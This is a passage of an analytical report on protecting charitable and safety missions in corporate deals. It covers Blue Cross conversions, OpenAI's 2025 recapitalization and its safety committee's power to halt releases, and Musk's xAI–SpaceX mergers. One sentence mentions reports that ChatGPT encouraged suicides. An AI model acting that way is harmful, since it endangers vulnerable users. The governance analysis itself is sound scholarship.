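Outsiders soon bid $135 million and $200 million, and the hospital company Humana bid $225 million. The board rejected the first two bids. In an ordinary company a rival bidder could have gone straight to the shareholders, but Health Net had none, as the Los Angeles Times (1991) pointed out. Only state officials could overrule the board, and Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, pressed them to demand more. The conversion went ahead in 1992 and created the California Wellness Foundation. In *Our Story*, the foundation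 credits activists who fought for a fairly valued endowment. The foundation has $1 billion today, after three decades of investing and giving.

Blue Cross of California converted less directly. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, which later bid for CareFirst. The parent stayed a nonprofit and kept 80% of the shares. *WellPoint Health Networks Inc*, a company history, explains that some Blue Cross executives sat on WellPoint's board, and that California law required no payment to charity when only a subsidiary converted. Consumers Union and the state's medical association called this a loophole.

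| What Blue Cross of California would give to charity | Amount |
|---|---|
| The state's first ruling | Nothing |
| WellPoint's first offer | $100 million |
| Plan announced in September 1994 | More than $2 billion |
| Terms announced in February 1996 | About $3 billion |

Gary Mendoza, the state's commissioner of corporations, turned down the $100 million, according to Governing's *Stinging the Blues*. By 1994 both the state and consumer groups were putting pressure on Blue Cross (Los Angeles Times, 1994). Regulators eventually made it dedicate its entire 80% stake in WellPoint to charity. One new foundation received $2.1 billion and another $900 million, the Los Angeles Business Journal reports.

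Correcting a bad valuation explains only part of the thirtyfold increase. The $100 million was a proposed donation rather than an estimate of what Blue Cross was worth, and the later figures depended on WellPoint's share price. Health Net is better evidence that insiders undervalued a charity, because several outsiders offered more for the same business at about the same time.

In other states, the result depended heavily on state officials. In 1995, Georgia's legislature let the state's Blue Cross plan convert with no duty to use its assets for the public, and the insurance commissioner approved giving the stock to policyholders, according to Consumer Reports (2013). Community groups sued. In Ohio, the attorney general accused the Blue Cross plan of failing to protect its charitable assets and won a settlement that put them in a foundation. New Jersey's plan gave up on converting in 1997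 after losing to the attorney general in court.

Nobody seems to have compared what charities received with what the insurers were worth across a large number of conversions. The evidence that insiders offered too little therefore comes from deals that drew opposition. The prices in deals that drew little opposition may have been fair, or they may have been too low without anyone checking.

### What happened to premiums and care

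*The Impact of Blue Cross Conversions on Accessibility* (Hall and Conover, 2003) reviewed the evidence and found no serious statewide harm to the affordability or availability of care. Converted plans did not seem to have raised prices faster than medical costs rose. The clearest change was that they bargained harder with doctors and hospitals.

Larsen's experts also reached mixed conclusions. The economist Roger Feldman and two colleagues found that for-profit HMOs charged 4.4% less than nonprofit ones but spent a larger share of their income on administration. Members of the for-profit HMOs spent fewer days in hospital, which could mean less waste or less care. In a survey of Californian hospitals, 46% rated WellPoint's Blue Cross HMO the worst health plan and 7% rated it the best.

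Later work found harms that averages had hidden. *Does it Matter if Your Health Insurer is For-Profit* (Dafny and Ramanarayanan, 2012) studied Blue Cross conversions in 28 local markets across 11 states. Premiums did not change significantly on average, but they rose where the converting plan had a large share of the market. The published version (Dafny, 2019) reports that rival insurers in those markets also raised their premiums, and that more people enrolled in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, so taxpayers probably bore some of the cost of conversion. Dafny attributes the increases to for-profit insurers being more likely to use their market power.

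This research supports Larsen's decision in hindsight. Nancy Beaulieu's *Health Plan Conversions* (2003), a case study of the proposed sale, found that CareFirst had substantial market power in parts of its territory. It was therefore the kind of insurer whose conversion tended to raise premiums, and a fair price would not have prevented an increase.

### How far the precedent reaches

The most useful feature of these cases for protecting a safety mission is that an official had to approve the deal. The managers did not choose or pay Larsen, and he could hire his own experts, consider more than the price and compel the managers to testify. CareFirst had directors, bankers, consultants and lawyers, and none of them stopped a sale that he found unlawful. A public benefit corporation faces no such review unless a charity is involved, as with OpenAI.

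How much an official's power achieves depends on the official and the law. The department that won $3 billion from Blue Cross of California had first ruled that the insurer owed nothing, and in Georgia legislators changed the rules. Where officials did hold out, consumer groups had usually been pressing them.

Refusing also had few downsides in Maryland. CareFirst was profitable and kept insuring people, and Larsen had evidence that it could manage without WellPoint's money. An AI company that cannot raise capital may fall behind less careful rivals within months, while the review of CareFirst took nearly fourteen months. Larsen could also draw on years of data about converted insurers, but an official judging what a change of control would do to AI safety has no comparable record.

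The biggest difference from AI companies is that grants can replace much of what a charitable insurer did. California's two Blue Cross foundations give more than $200 million a year to improve access to health care, according to Consumer Reports' *Conversions 101*. Foundations do drift from the original purpose. Managed Care's *Health Plan Foundations* notes that most define health broadly, and that the California Wellness Foundation awards a peace prize. But a grant to a clinic still does much of what a charitable insurer was for, whereas no grant can give a foundation the power to halt the release of a dangerous AI model.

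Maryland's law did let Larsen count a control premium, the extra amount a buyer pays for the power to run a company, as part of fair value. But that premium reflects only what control is worth to the buyer, so a commissioner who considered only fair value would have approved the imaginary charity's sale of its right to halt releases. Only the separate duty to consider the effect on the community could have led him to refuse.

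Finally, a state official protects the people of one state. American Medical News (2004) reported that after Maryland's legislators imposed reforms on CareFirst in 2003, Delaware's insurance commissioner ordered the Delaware plan to leave the group because she feared the reforms would limit its growth and hurt its members. Maryland had threatened to revoke CareFirst's licence if it moved its assets to Washington to convert there. That threat worked on an insurer whose millions of customers in the state could not follow it, but an AI company can serve the same customers from almost anywhere.

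## OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalization, a change in who holds which claims on a company. Its nonprofit parent gave up its old rights over the company for ordinary shares and a narrower set of powers. Maryland's insurance commissioner could refuse the sale of CareFirst under a law written for such deals. California's comparable law covers health facilities, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from the company's lawyers to Attorney General Rob Bonta. The mission therefore depended on the nonprofit's own directors and on two attorneys general with general powers over charities.

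### What the nonprofit had to lose

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. By 2018 its board had concluded that donations could never pay for enough computing power, and in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary. It put assets into the subsidiary in return for a stake. According to OpenAI, the stake matched the assets' market value, based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had requested.

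Investors and staff in OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary could earn profits only up to a cap, and any profit above it belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also managed the subsidiary outright, and OpenAI warned investors that its mission came before profit. OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

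In a conflicted deal, the minority usually needs protection from a controller, as Company A's did. At OpenAI, the party at risk was the nonprofit, which was itself the controller, at least on paper. Its directors might favour the investors and staff who stood to receive what it gave up. The deal turned the staff's capped profit units into ordinary equity, according to the National Law Review. Sam Altman ran the company and sat on the nonprofit's board, which governed both organizations.

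### From the first plan to the closing

Under the plan that OpenAI announced in December 2024, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the whole business. The nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and would no longer control the company or have any special say over safety. Independent financial advisers would determine a fair value for its shares. The nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

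Refusing to restructure was becoming expensive. Investors in a late-2024 funding round wanted a new structure within two years, and a later round led by SoftBank required one by the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025). OpenAI might have had to pay back $26.6 billion, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, a critical account by a journalist who had followed the deal for a year. Lynch's committee gave in because Alcatel had a worse offer ready, whereas OpenAI was under the nonprofit's control when it signed the contracts that made refusal expensive.

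In February 2025 Elon Musk, a co-founder who owned a rival AI company, bid $97.4 billion for the nonprofit. Press reports at the time put the stake the nonprofit would get under OpenAI's plan at about $30 billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Musk's bid was also for control. But the nonprofit was going to lose control under the December plan anyway, so its directors had reason to ask why an outsider would pay three times as much. OpenAI called the bid a sham meant to disrupt its fundraising, and Musk's lawyers had said he would drop it if OpenAI gave up its for-profit plan. A hostile bid can still be informative, as the outside bids for Health Net were, but it is less reliable when the bidder gains from causing trouble.

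Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI then considered giving the nonprofit's board special voting rights, which could also fend off a takeover. *Why Elon Musk may yet prevail* (Meyer, 2025) reports that in March a federal judge declined to block the restructuring immediately but offered Musk an early trial.

OpenAI changed course on May 5 with a new plan under which the nonprofit would keep control of the board and become a large shareholder in the PBC. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, the chairman, Bret Taylor, said the directors had listened to civic leaders and regulators, and Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company. The new plan still removed the profit caps, which was investors' main demand.

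In the autumn, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged both attorneys general to reject a version of the recapitalization that gave the nonprofit a $100 billion stake. The final stake was 26%, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, which had the power to block the deal, agreed to it in return for a stake worth $135 billion and new terms. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's research until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first, and that OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing.

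### Which safeguards the nonprofit had

OpenAI's board had used a special committee before the 2025 recapitalization. After the directors dismissed Altman in 2023 and then took him back, a special committee supervised the law firm WilmerHale's review of these events. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents, according to OpenAI.

No such committee for the recapitalization appears in the company's letter to Bonta, in Delaware's announcement or in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office signed with OpenAI the day before the closing. The memorandum makes the deal conditional on approval by the nonprofit's board and does not mention a smaller group. None of the three documents shows whether Altman took part in the decision.

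OpenAI's letter relies instead on the quality of the board. It names eight independent directors, including a former Treasury secretary, a former head of the National Security Agency and a former head of the Gates Foundation. Obsolete disputed the independence of three of them, Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Adebayo Ogunlesi, who ran businesses that were OpenAI's customers or stood to gain from its growth. A ninth, Fidji Simo, left the board in May 2025 to become a senior executive at OpenAI.

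Delaware's courts would not automatically disqualify a director whose company buys software from OpenAI. But even by Obsolete's strict count, five directors had no such tie. The board could have formed a committee of those five with the power to refuse the deal, and there is no public explanation of why it did not.

A committee would also have had to address the overlap between the two boards, a conflict separate from directors' outside business ties. Eight of the nine people on the nonprofit's board would also sit on the new company's board, so they settled how much power the nonprofit would keep over a company they were about to direct. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooks the dismissal of Altman, although it lasted only days.

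In its December 2024 plan, OpenAI promised independent financial advisers, but the later documents do not name them or explain whether they worked for the nonprofit or for OpenAI as a whole. The lawyers from Jenner & Block and Wachtell Lipton who wrote to Bonta defended OpenAI as a whole, and one of them, William Savitt, later led its defence against Musk in court. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that had opposed the first plan, was still asking whether the nonprofit's board had its own lawyers.

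The California memorandum contains wording close to that of a fairness opinion. Relying on several assurances, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit, Bonta agreed not to object. A bank normally gives that assurance, and the words "or reasonable" loosen it. Here OpenAI gave it, and the memorandum does not mention a bank's opinion. The company's assurance is useful mainly because Bonta reserved his rights if the information he relied on turned out to be wrong.

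The investment bank Moelis & Company came closest to the role of an independent valuer. Most banks that write fairness opinions depend on the company's managers for the job, but Moelis worked for Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who represented the public. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer in the coalition, reports that both attorneys general had financial advisers who confirmed that the terms were fair to the nonprofit. Delaware's announcement does not include the valuation, the method or the fee, so outsiders cannot check the work as shareholders can check a published opinion.

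Nobody held anything like a minority vote. A charity has no shareholders, and the beneficiaries of this one are, in the words of Delaware News, "all of humanity". People outside the company could write letters, and more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups formed a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI also convened a commission of civic leaders, but only to advise on its philanthropy. None of these groups could refuse the deal, but Microsoft could, and it negotiated its own terms.

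### What the attorneys general obtained

Jennings began her review in October 2024 and spent more than a year on it. Because she and Bonta could have sued to stop the deal, they had a say in it that the nonprofit's beneficiaries otherwise lacked. OpenAI revised its plan in May 2025 after they objected to the first one. In September, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to the board that they would require and enforce safety as part of OpenAI's charitable mission.

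Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the first plan and the result:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full management control | None beyond its shares | Appoints the board, approves safety and security decisions |
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only for safety and security |
| Nonprofit's share of the company | About 2%, by press reports | About 9% to 19%, by press reports | 26%, plus a warrant |
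| Profits above the caps | All to the nonprofit | No caps | No caps |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |

A warrant is a right to get more shares later. This one grants shares only if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the board through a special class of stock, Class N. Only the Foundation can appoint the PBC's directors, and it can remove them at any time. The other shareholders can also remove directors with two-thirds of the votes, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, the others need 66.7 of the remaining 74 points, or about 90% of their own votes, which would be very hard to get. If the Foundation sold shares until it held 10%, the others would need only 74% of theirs.

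On safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is much stronger than the usual duty of a PBC's directors, who must balance the mission with those interests. The rule does not cover other matters on which profit and the mission may conflict. Not For Private Gain gave lobbying as an example.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board but can attend all its meetings and receives its papers. In November 2025 the other three members, D'Angelo, the former general Paul Nakasone and the former Sony executive Nicole Seligman, were also directors of the PBC, so most of the committee had duties to the company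 whose releases it could halt.

Outsiders do not know exactly how far the committee's power extends. Neither the contract that gives it an approval right nor the 2024 resolution that defines its authority is public, and the company's charter does not define "safety and security". Depending on how broadly the committee reads that phrase, it could stop almost any release or leave most of the work on a dangerous model to the company's managers.

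The Foundation must also approve changes to the company's mission, a sale of the company or its material assets, and the issue of most new shares that can vote on directors. The company must provide, without charge, the staff, technology and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what it needs. At least two of the Foundation's directors, including Kolter, had to be off the PBC's board within a year.

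Bonta's office must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a loss of its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The office can hire experts to study the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The company must publish a yearly report on its progress toward the mission and meet Bonta's staff at least quarterly. Any dispute goes to a court in San Francisco.

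Bonta's right to notice is weaker than the veto held by Maryland's commissioner, who spent nearly fourteen months on CareFirst. Bonta would have 21 days to analyse a deal worth perhaps hundreds of billions, and would then have to persuade a judge to stop it. It helps that the 21 days do not start until his office has all the material facts. He also has a signed agreement to enforce, so his case need not rest entirely on the vague duties of a charity's directors.

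Whitmer thinks the agreement also gives shareholders a stronger case, because OpenAI's directors, unlike those of an ordinary PBC, are not allowed to consider profit in safety decisions. A shareholder with enough stock to sue would only have to show that the directors considered profit, though proving what directors were thinking is still hard.

Obsolete doubted that law decided the outcome. Both attorneys general are elected, OpenAI was one of the world's most powerful companies, and its executives had reportedly talked about leaving California. Altman said he had promised Bonta that OpenAI would not leave if sued. The first item in the memorandum is the promise to keep the headquarters in the state. This has no obvious benefit for humanity, but it keeps the company within reach of the official who supervises its nonprofit.

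### Did the nonprofit get enough?

The nonprofit's reported stake rose from $30 billion in January 2025 to $130 billion at closing. OpenAI's rising valuation, to which Obsolete attributed the increase, explains only part of it. At the final valuation of $500 billion, the 9% to 19% share in the first plan would have been worth $45 billion to $95 billion. The other $35 billion to $85 billion came from a larger share of the company. It is reasonable to credit some of that larger share to the attorneys general, although the early figure was only a press report and Musk's bid may have helped.

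The harder comparison is with the profits above the caps. Suppose *V* is what OpenAI eventually turns out to be worth and *K* is the value at which investors and staff have all reached their caps. If the nonprofit held 2% below the caps and everything above them, the old terms gave it 0.02 × *V* up to *K*, and 0.02 × *K* + (*V* − *K*) beyond it. The new terms give it 0.26 × *V* and the warrant. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps, so the following table uses an invented *K* of $1 trillion:

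| OpenAI's eventual value | Old terms | New terms, without the warrant |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,020 billion | $520 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4,020 billion | $1,300 billion |

The new terms are far better than the old ones if OpenAI does moderately well, but far worse if it does extremely well. The two are worth the same when *V* is about 1.32 times *K*. If the only possible outcomes were $500 billion and $5 trillion, the old terms would be worth more on average whenever the probability of the larger outcome was above about 4%. With *K* at $3 trillion, that threshold would be about 14%.

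The warrant narrows the gap but probably does not close it. It would start to pay once OpenAI is worth around $5 trillion, and Obsolete cites a report that it could then bring the Foundation hundreds of billions of dollars. The table shows a gap of $2.7 trillion at that value. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that a tax filing valued the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion and its rights to shares at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. The second figure is probably the warrant, which would mean the accountants assigned substantial value to the chance of enormous growth.

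OpenAI's founders created the caps because they took that chance seriously. Altman now argued that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. If he is right, the nonprofit gave up something of little value. But investors who expected the caps never to matter had no reason to insist on removing them, and Obsolete took their insistence as a sign that they thought the caps might matter.

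The law professor David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, testified that in 2025 and in an earlier deal with Microsoft the nonprofit had given up significant value without adequately evaluating what it got in return. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft's lawyer asked him whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that it could have had more. His testimony assumed that Musk's lawyers would prove their version of the facts, and Musk was paying him. But his complaint was about process, and OpenAI could largely have answered it by publishing an independent valuation of the caps.

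The lawyer's question makes more sense for this charity than it would for a minority shareholder. For most charities $130 billion would be plenty, and an extra $100 billion might add little to what the Foundation can do for AI safety. The loss of full control is a bigger concern for the mission. Critics such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said that control alone entitled the nonprofit to 20% to 40% of the company. OpenAI replied that no premium was due because control had not changed hands. The nonprofit kept control over the board and safety, but it lost direct control of everything else and its claim to govern AGI. Microsoft, whose old licence excluded AGI, may now commercialise it through 2032.

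The warrant may also affect the Foundation's judgment on safety. Not For Private Gain objected that a payment for tenfold growth within 15 years rewards speed. If a pause for safety delayed that growth until the sixteenth year, the Foundation would get nothing from the warrant. With 15 years to go, one delayed model is unlikely to matter much, but the incentive to avoid delays will grow if OpenAI is close to the target as the deadline approaches.

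### Did OpenAI need the deal?

OpenAI's main defence was that it needed more capital to pursue its mission. GPT-3 had needed more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released two years earlier. Musk's AI company had raised over $12 billion, and Meta and Google planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion on AI in 2025. Many investors had declined to invest in OpenAI because of its unusual structure. If it fell behind, companies with no charitable mission might end up controlling AGI.

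This claim is much more credible than CareFirst's similar one. OpenAI expected to burn $115 billion through 2029, and computing power is what limits an AI company. It is less clear that OpenAI needed to remove the caps. Luigi Zingales, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that a cap of 100 times the money invested hardly limits fundraising. OpenAI had raised billions under the old terms, and investors in later rounds would obviously benefit from better ones.

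OpenAI also rejected the comparison with insurers, arguing that nothing was being converted. The nonprofit remained a nonprofit, and its subsidiary changed from one kind of for-profit company to another. OpenAI cited as precedent Mozilla, a nonprofit that controls the company behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla shows that the structure is legal and can last, but it never promised the public nearly all of the wealth above a cap.

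Not For Private Gain, which had fought the first plan, still thought the restructuring contradicted the charitable mission but called the final version a substantial improvement. Whitmer considered the final version better than the December plan, hard to call great compared with the structure OpenAI already had, and bad compared with what OpenAI should have been.

### The first year

Musk's lawsuit went to trial in the spring of 2026. His lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos. Musk wanted up to $134 billion for the nonprofit, the removal of Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, and a reversal of the restructuring, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

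The jury never considered that argument. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that, after three weeks of testimony, jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust. OpenAI said that period had begun by 2019, when it created the for-profit arm. Musk said the breach was complete only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment came with changes to the profit caps.

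The May 18 verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. She said substantial evidence supported the finding, which would make an appeal difficult, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Musk's lawyer still planned to appeal. No court has decided whether the 2025 terms were fair to the nonprofit. The case suggests that anyone who wants to enforce a mission should sue at the first departure from it, even though the harm is hardest to prove then.

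The trial produced evidence that would otherwise have stayed private. The safety committee had formally requested two delays, and Kolter testified that its requests for information had also held up other models. That is better evidence of real control than Weissman had in 2025, though nobody outside OpenAI knows which models Kolter meant or how long they were delayed. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. That is hard to reconcile with an agreement that gives the nonprofit's committee the final decision on safety.

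Court papers also showed ordinary conflicts of interest around the board, including Altman's stakes, worth more than $2 billion in total, in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. According to the critics' *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all had shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the recapitalization. The main risk in a contract like that is that OpenAI overpays, which a committee of directors with no stake in Cerebras could judge with advice from its own experts. But D'Angelo's stake could also matter to the mission if he is still on the safety committee, because a pause in OpenAI's work might reduce its demand for chips.

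The first new directors after the deal were the bankers David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026. Both ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. On September 9 the Foundation appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its own board only, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director who sits only on that board. *OpenAI Report Card* dismissed this as the bare minimum, timed to calm the uproar over the attack on Hugging Face. The timing is suspicious, but Christiano was a good choice. Not For Private Gain had asked for a new director with relevant expertise, and few people have more than he does. The directors who sit on both boards can still outvote Christiano and Kolter on everything the full board decides.

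The same report card, published a year after the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also criticised the company for dissolving four safety teams over about two years and removing safety from its mission. Not For Private Gain, however, found no change to the mission since the restructuring. The two are probably describing different texts, since the report card refers to the wording of a mission statement, while the agreement protects the purpose in the nonprofit's legal charter, which includes supporting efforts to develop AGI safely.

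Not For Private Gain also reviewed 20 commitments in September. It rated five as met and three as potentially broken, including the duty to put the mission first in safety decisions and the duty to give the Foundation enough resources. It could only presume that OpenAI was meeting another eight, because it found no public evidence either way. A minority shareholder in a listed company would know much more about a transaction a year after it closed.

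The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025 and held $167 billion in shares and rights at the end of it, according to Slashdot. It gave away $41 million that year and planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. One billion dollars is less than 1% of its assets. American law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, but the rule does not apply to the Foundation because it is a public charity. It may be wise to build up a staff before spending billions, but Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, by 2030 it will be too late for much of the safety work the Foundation could have funded.

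### Control after a public offering

OpenAI has filed initial paperwork to sell shares to the public, perhaps in 2027 or sooner, at a valuation that could reach $1 trillion. According to *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), it would be the first charity of its kind to take a company it controls public. Bracy is a member of EyesOnOpenAI, which has asked the US securities regulator to pause or attach conditions to the offering until OpenAI fully discloses the risks of this structure.

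Class N stock is separate from the Foundation's ordinary shares, so the Foundation could sell its entire 26% stake and still appoint the board. Selling would also remove much of its financial reason to oppose a pause, since it would no longer lose billions if the share price fell. But it would have no ordinary votes to stop other shareholders from removing directors. Investors may also press for limits on Class N before they buy. The California memorandum leaves the decision to give up Class N shares to the Foundation's board, and nine of its eleven directors also serve the company.

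Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contract would survive the offering. It also pointed out that special voting stock can entrench insiders. If most of the Foundation's directors are loyal to the company first, Class N mainly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the stock protects the safety mission or the insiders until the Foundation uses it to replace a director whom the company's managers want to keep.

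## Musk's combinations of X, xAI and SpaceX, and the proposed Tesla merger

While Elon Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, he was combining his own AI company with his other businesses. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, bought the social network X in March 2025, and the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. All three companies were private at the time. In the autumn of 2026 SpaceX, which had since gone public, negotiated a merger with Tesla. Musk was on both sides of each deal, so the deals show how differently the same controller can proceed with private and public companies.

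### Two mergers in private

Musk had been a shareholder, director and officer of both X and xAI, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, a version of the offering document it filed before going public in June 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk’s SpaceX, xAI Merger* reports that one team from the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised Musk, xAI and X on their $100 billion merger. Unconnected companies would each have hired their own lawyers, since a lawyer who also works for the other side can hardly advise a client to reject the deal.

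SpaceX and xAI did hire separate law firms. Their deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, and SpaceX paid in its own shares. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) reported that the stated purpose was to launch data centres into space. SpaceX later told investors that it wanted to combine xAI's technology with its rockets and satellites. Critics saw the deal as a rescue of xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses.

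Both accounts can be true, and the other SpaceX shareholders mainly needed to know whether $250 billion was too much for xAI. At that price, xAI's shareholders received a fifth of the combined company. If SpaceX were worth $1 trillion but xAI only $150 billion, the combined company would be worth $1,150 billion and a fifth of it $230 billion. xAI's shareholders would gain $80 billion at the expense of SpaceX's, and someone who owned only SpaceX shares would lose 8% of their value.

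Musk would have gained much less than $80 billion, because he owned a large part of both companies. If, hypothetically, he held 50% of xAI and 40% of SpaceX, his net gain would be a tenth of the overpayment, or $8 billion. But as with SolarCity, he had a reason to want the deal apart from the price, because it gave xAI, a struggling company he had founded, access to SpaceX's money.

TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX and xAI merged without a fairness opinion from an investment bank and without consulting all their investors, though it cautions that public information about the deal was indirect. It describes a reverse triangular merger, in which the buyer's subsidiary merges into the target and the target survives as a subsidiary of the buyer. The buyer's shareholders normally get no vote on such a merger.

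SpaceX would have had less freedom as a listed company. Nasdaq, which it later joined, generally requires a shareholder vote when a company issues new shares equal to 20% or more of its existing shares, and SpaceX was issuing about 25%. Musk could probably have won that vote with his own shares, but SpaceX would first have had to explain the deal to its other shareholders.

The planners also set up two Nevada entities on January 21, 2026, according to *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026), an article on the D&O Diary, a website about directors' liability. If the important approvals went through those entities, Nevada's narrow version of a controller's duties might apply. The article quotes the columnist Matt Levine as saying that if the companies had been public, they would have needed committees, outside advisers, fairness opinions and a vote, and "someone would probably own the shares, dislike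 the merger, and sue".

### What SpaceX told its new investors

The D&O Diary expected the June share offering to bring the scrutiny that the private merger had avoided, but it brought only some. In the sections of its offering document on transactions with insiders, the board and its committees, SpaceX named no special committee, independent valuer or fairness opinion for the xAI merger. It also did not identify who had approved the deal or who had valued xAI at $250 billion. SpaceX promised a written policy under which its audit committee would review transactions with insiders, but the policy would take effect only with the offering, four months after the xAI merger.

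SpaceX seems to have had enough independent directors for a committee. Its board later classified five members as independent under Nasdaq's rules, and three of them had joined long before the merger: Donald Harrison, a Google executive, and the venture capitalists Steve Jurvetson and Luke Nosek. A judge might have questioned the impartiality of Harrison, because Google competes with xAI, and of Jurvetson, who had spent eleven years on Tesla's board. A committee of these three would still have been better placed than Musk to bargain for SpaceX's other shareholders.

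Antonio Gracias, whose friendship with Musk featured in the Tesla pay case, would have been a poor choice for a special committee. His investment firm, Valor, leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three contracts that require about $20.2 billion in payments, which SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries now guarantees. SpaceX's board did not classify him as independent but planned to put him on the committee that sets executives' pay. Ira Ehrenpreis, who chaired Tesla's pay committee in 2018, was to chair the SpaceX committee.

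The company's accounts provide no check on the price either. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) combines the past results of SpaceX, xAI and X because the mergers were "between entities under common control". A buyer using this method normally records the seller's assets at their old book values rather than revaluing them based on the price it paid.

Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports a complaint from SOC Investment Group, which advises union pension funds and owned no SpaceX stock. SOC told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and that SpaceX had not disclosed this. Musk had written in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC asked why SpaceX had not reported testing whether xAI's assets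 had lost value. Such a test would probably have checked the old book values, not the $250 billion price, but the departures make that price harder to defend.

The best evidence for SpaceX's side is the price investors paid in June, when the company sold $75 billion of shares at $135 each, valuing it at about $1.77 trillion. Excluding the new money, that is $1.69 trillion, 35% more than the February figure. In October SpaceX reported its first profit as a public company, and Anthropic had become a customer for xAI's spare computers. SpaceX's early shareholders may therefore have done very well out of the merger, but the price of the combined company cannot show whether xAI's owners received too large a part of it.

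### Suing SpaceX after the offering

American company law generally does not let shareholders sue on a company's behalf over events before they bought their shares. SpaceX's earlier investors and employees therefore have the best claim over the February merger. The bylaws that SpaceX adopted with the offering cover "all disputes" with its shareholders, so the company would probably apply them to a claim over the merger.

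A shareholder or group of shareholders must hold 3% of SpaceX's shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue on the company's behalf. Of the directors and executives, only Musk and Gracias had that much, counting the shares that Valor's funds hold. A federal court has upheld a similar threshold at another Texas company.

Investors with a smaller stake can sue for their own losses, but the bylaws ban class actions, in which many people with the same complaint share one case. In the example above, someone with $10,000 of SpaceX stock would lose $800, far less than a lawsuit costs. A million such investors would lose $800 million in total but could not bring one case together unless SpaceX agreed.

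Each case has to go to the Texas Business Court, without a jury. SpaceX contends that this includes claims under a federal securities law that normally only federal courts can hear, but admits that the position is untested. If a court rejects it in a final ruling, the dispute goes to private arbitration in Houston. When more than three claims arise from the same conduct within three years, the arbitrators hear the first one filed and the rest wait.

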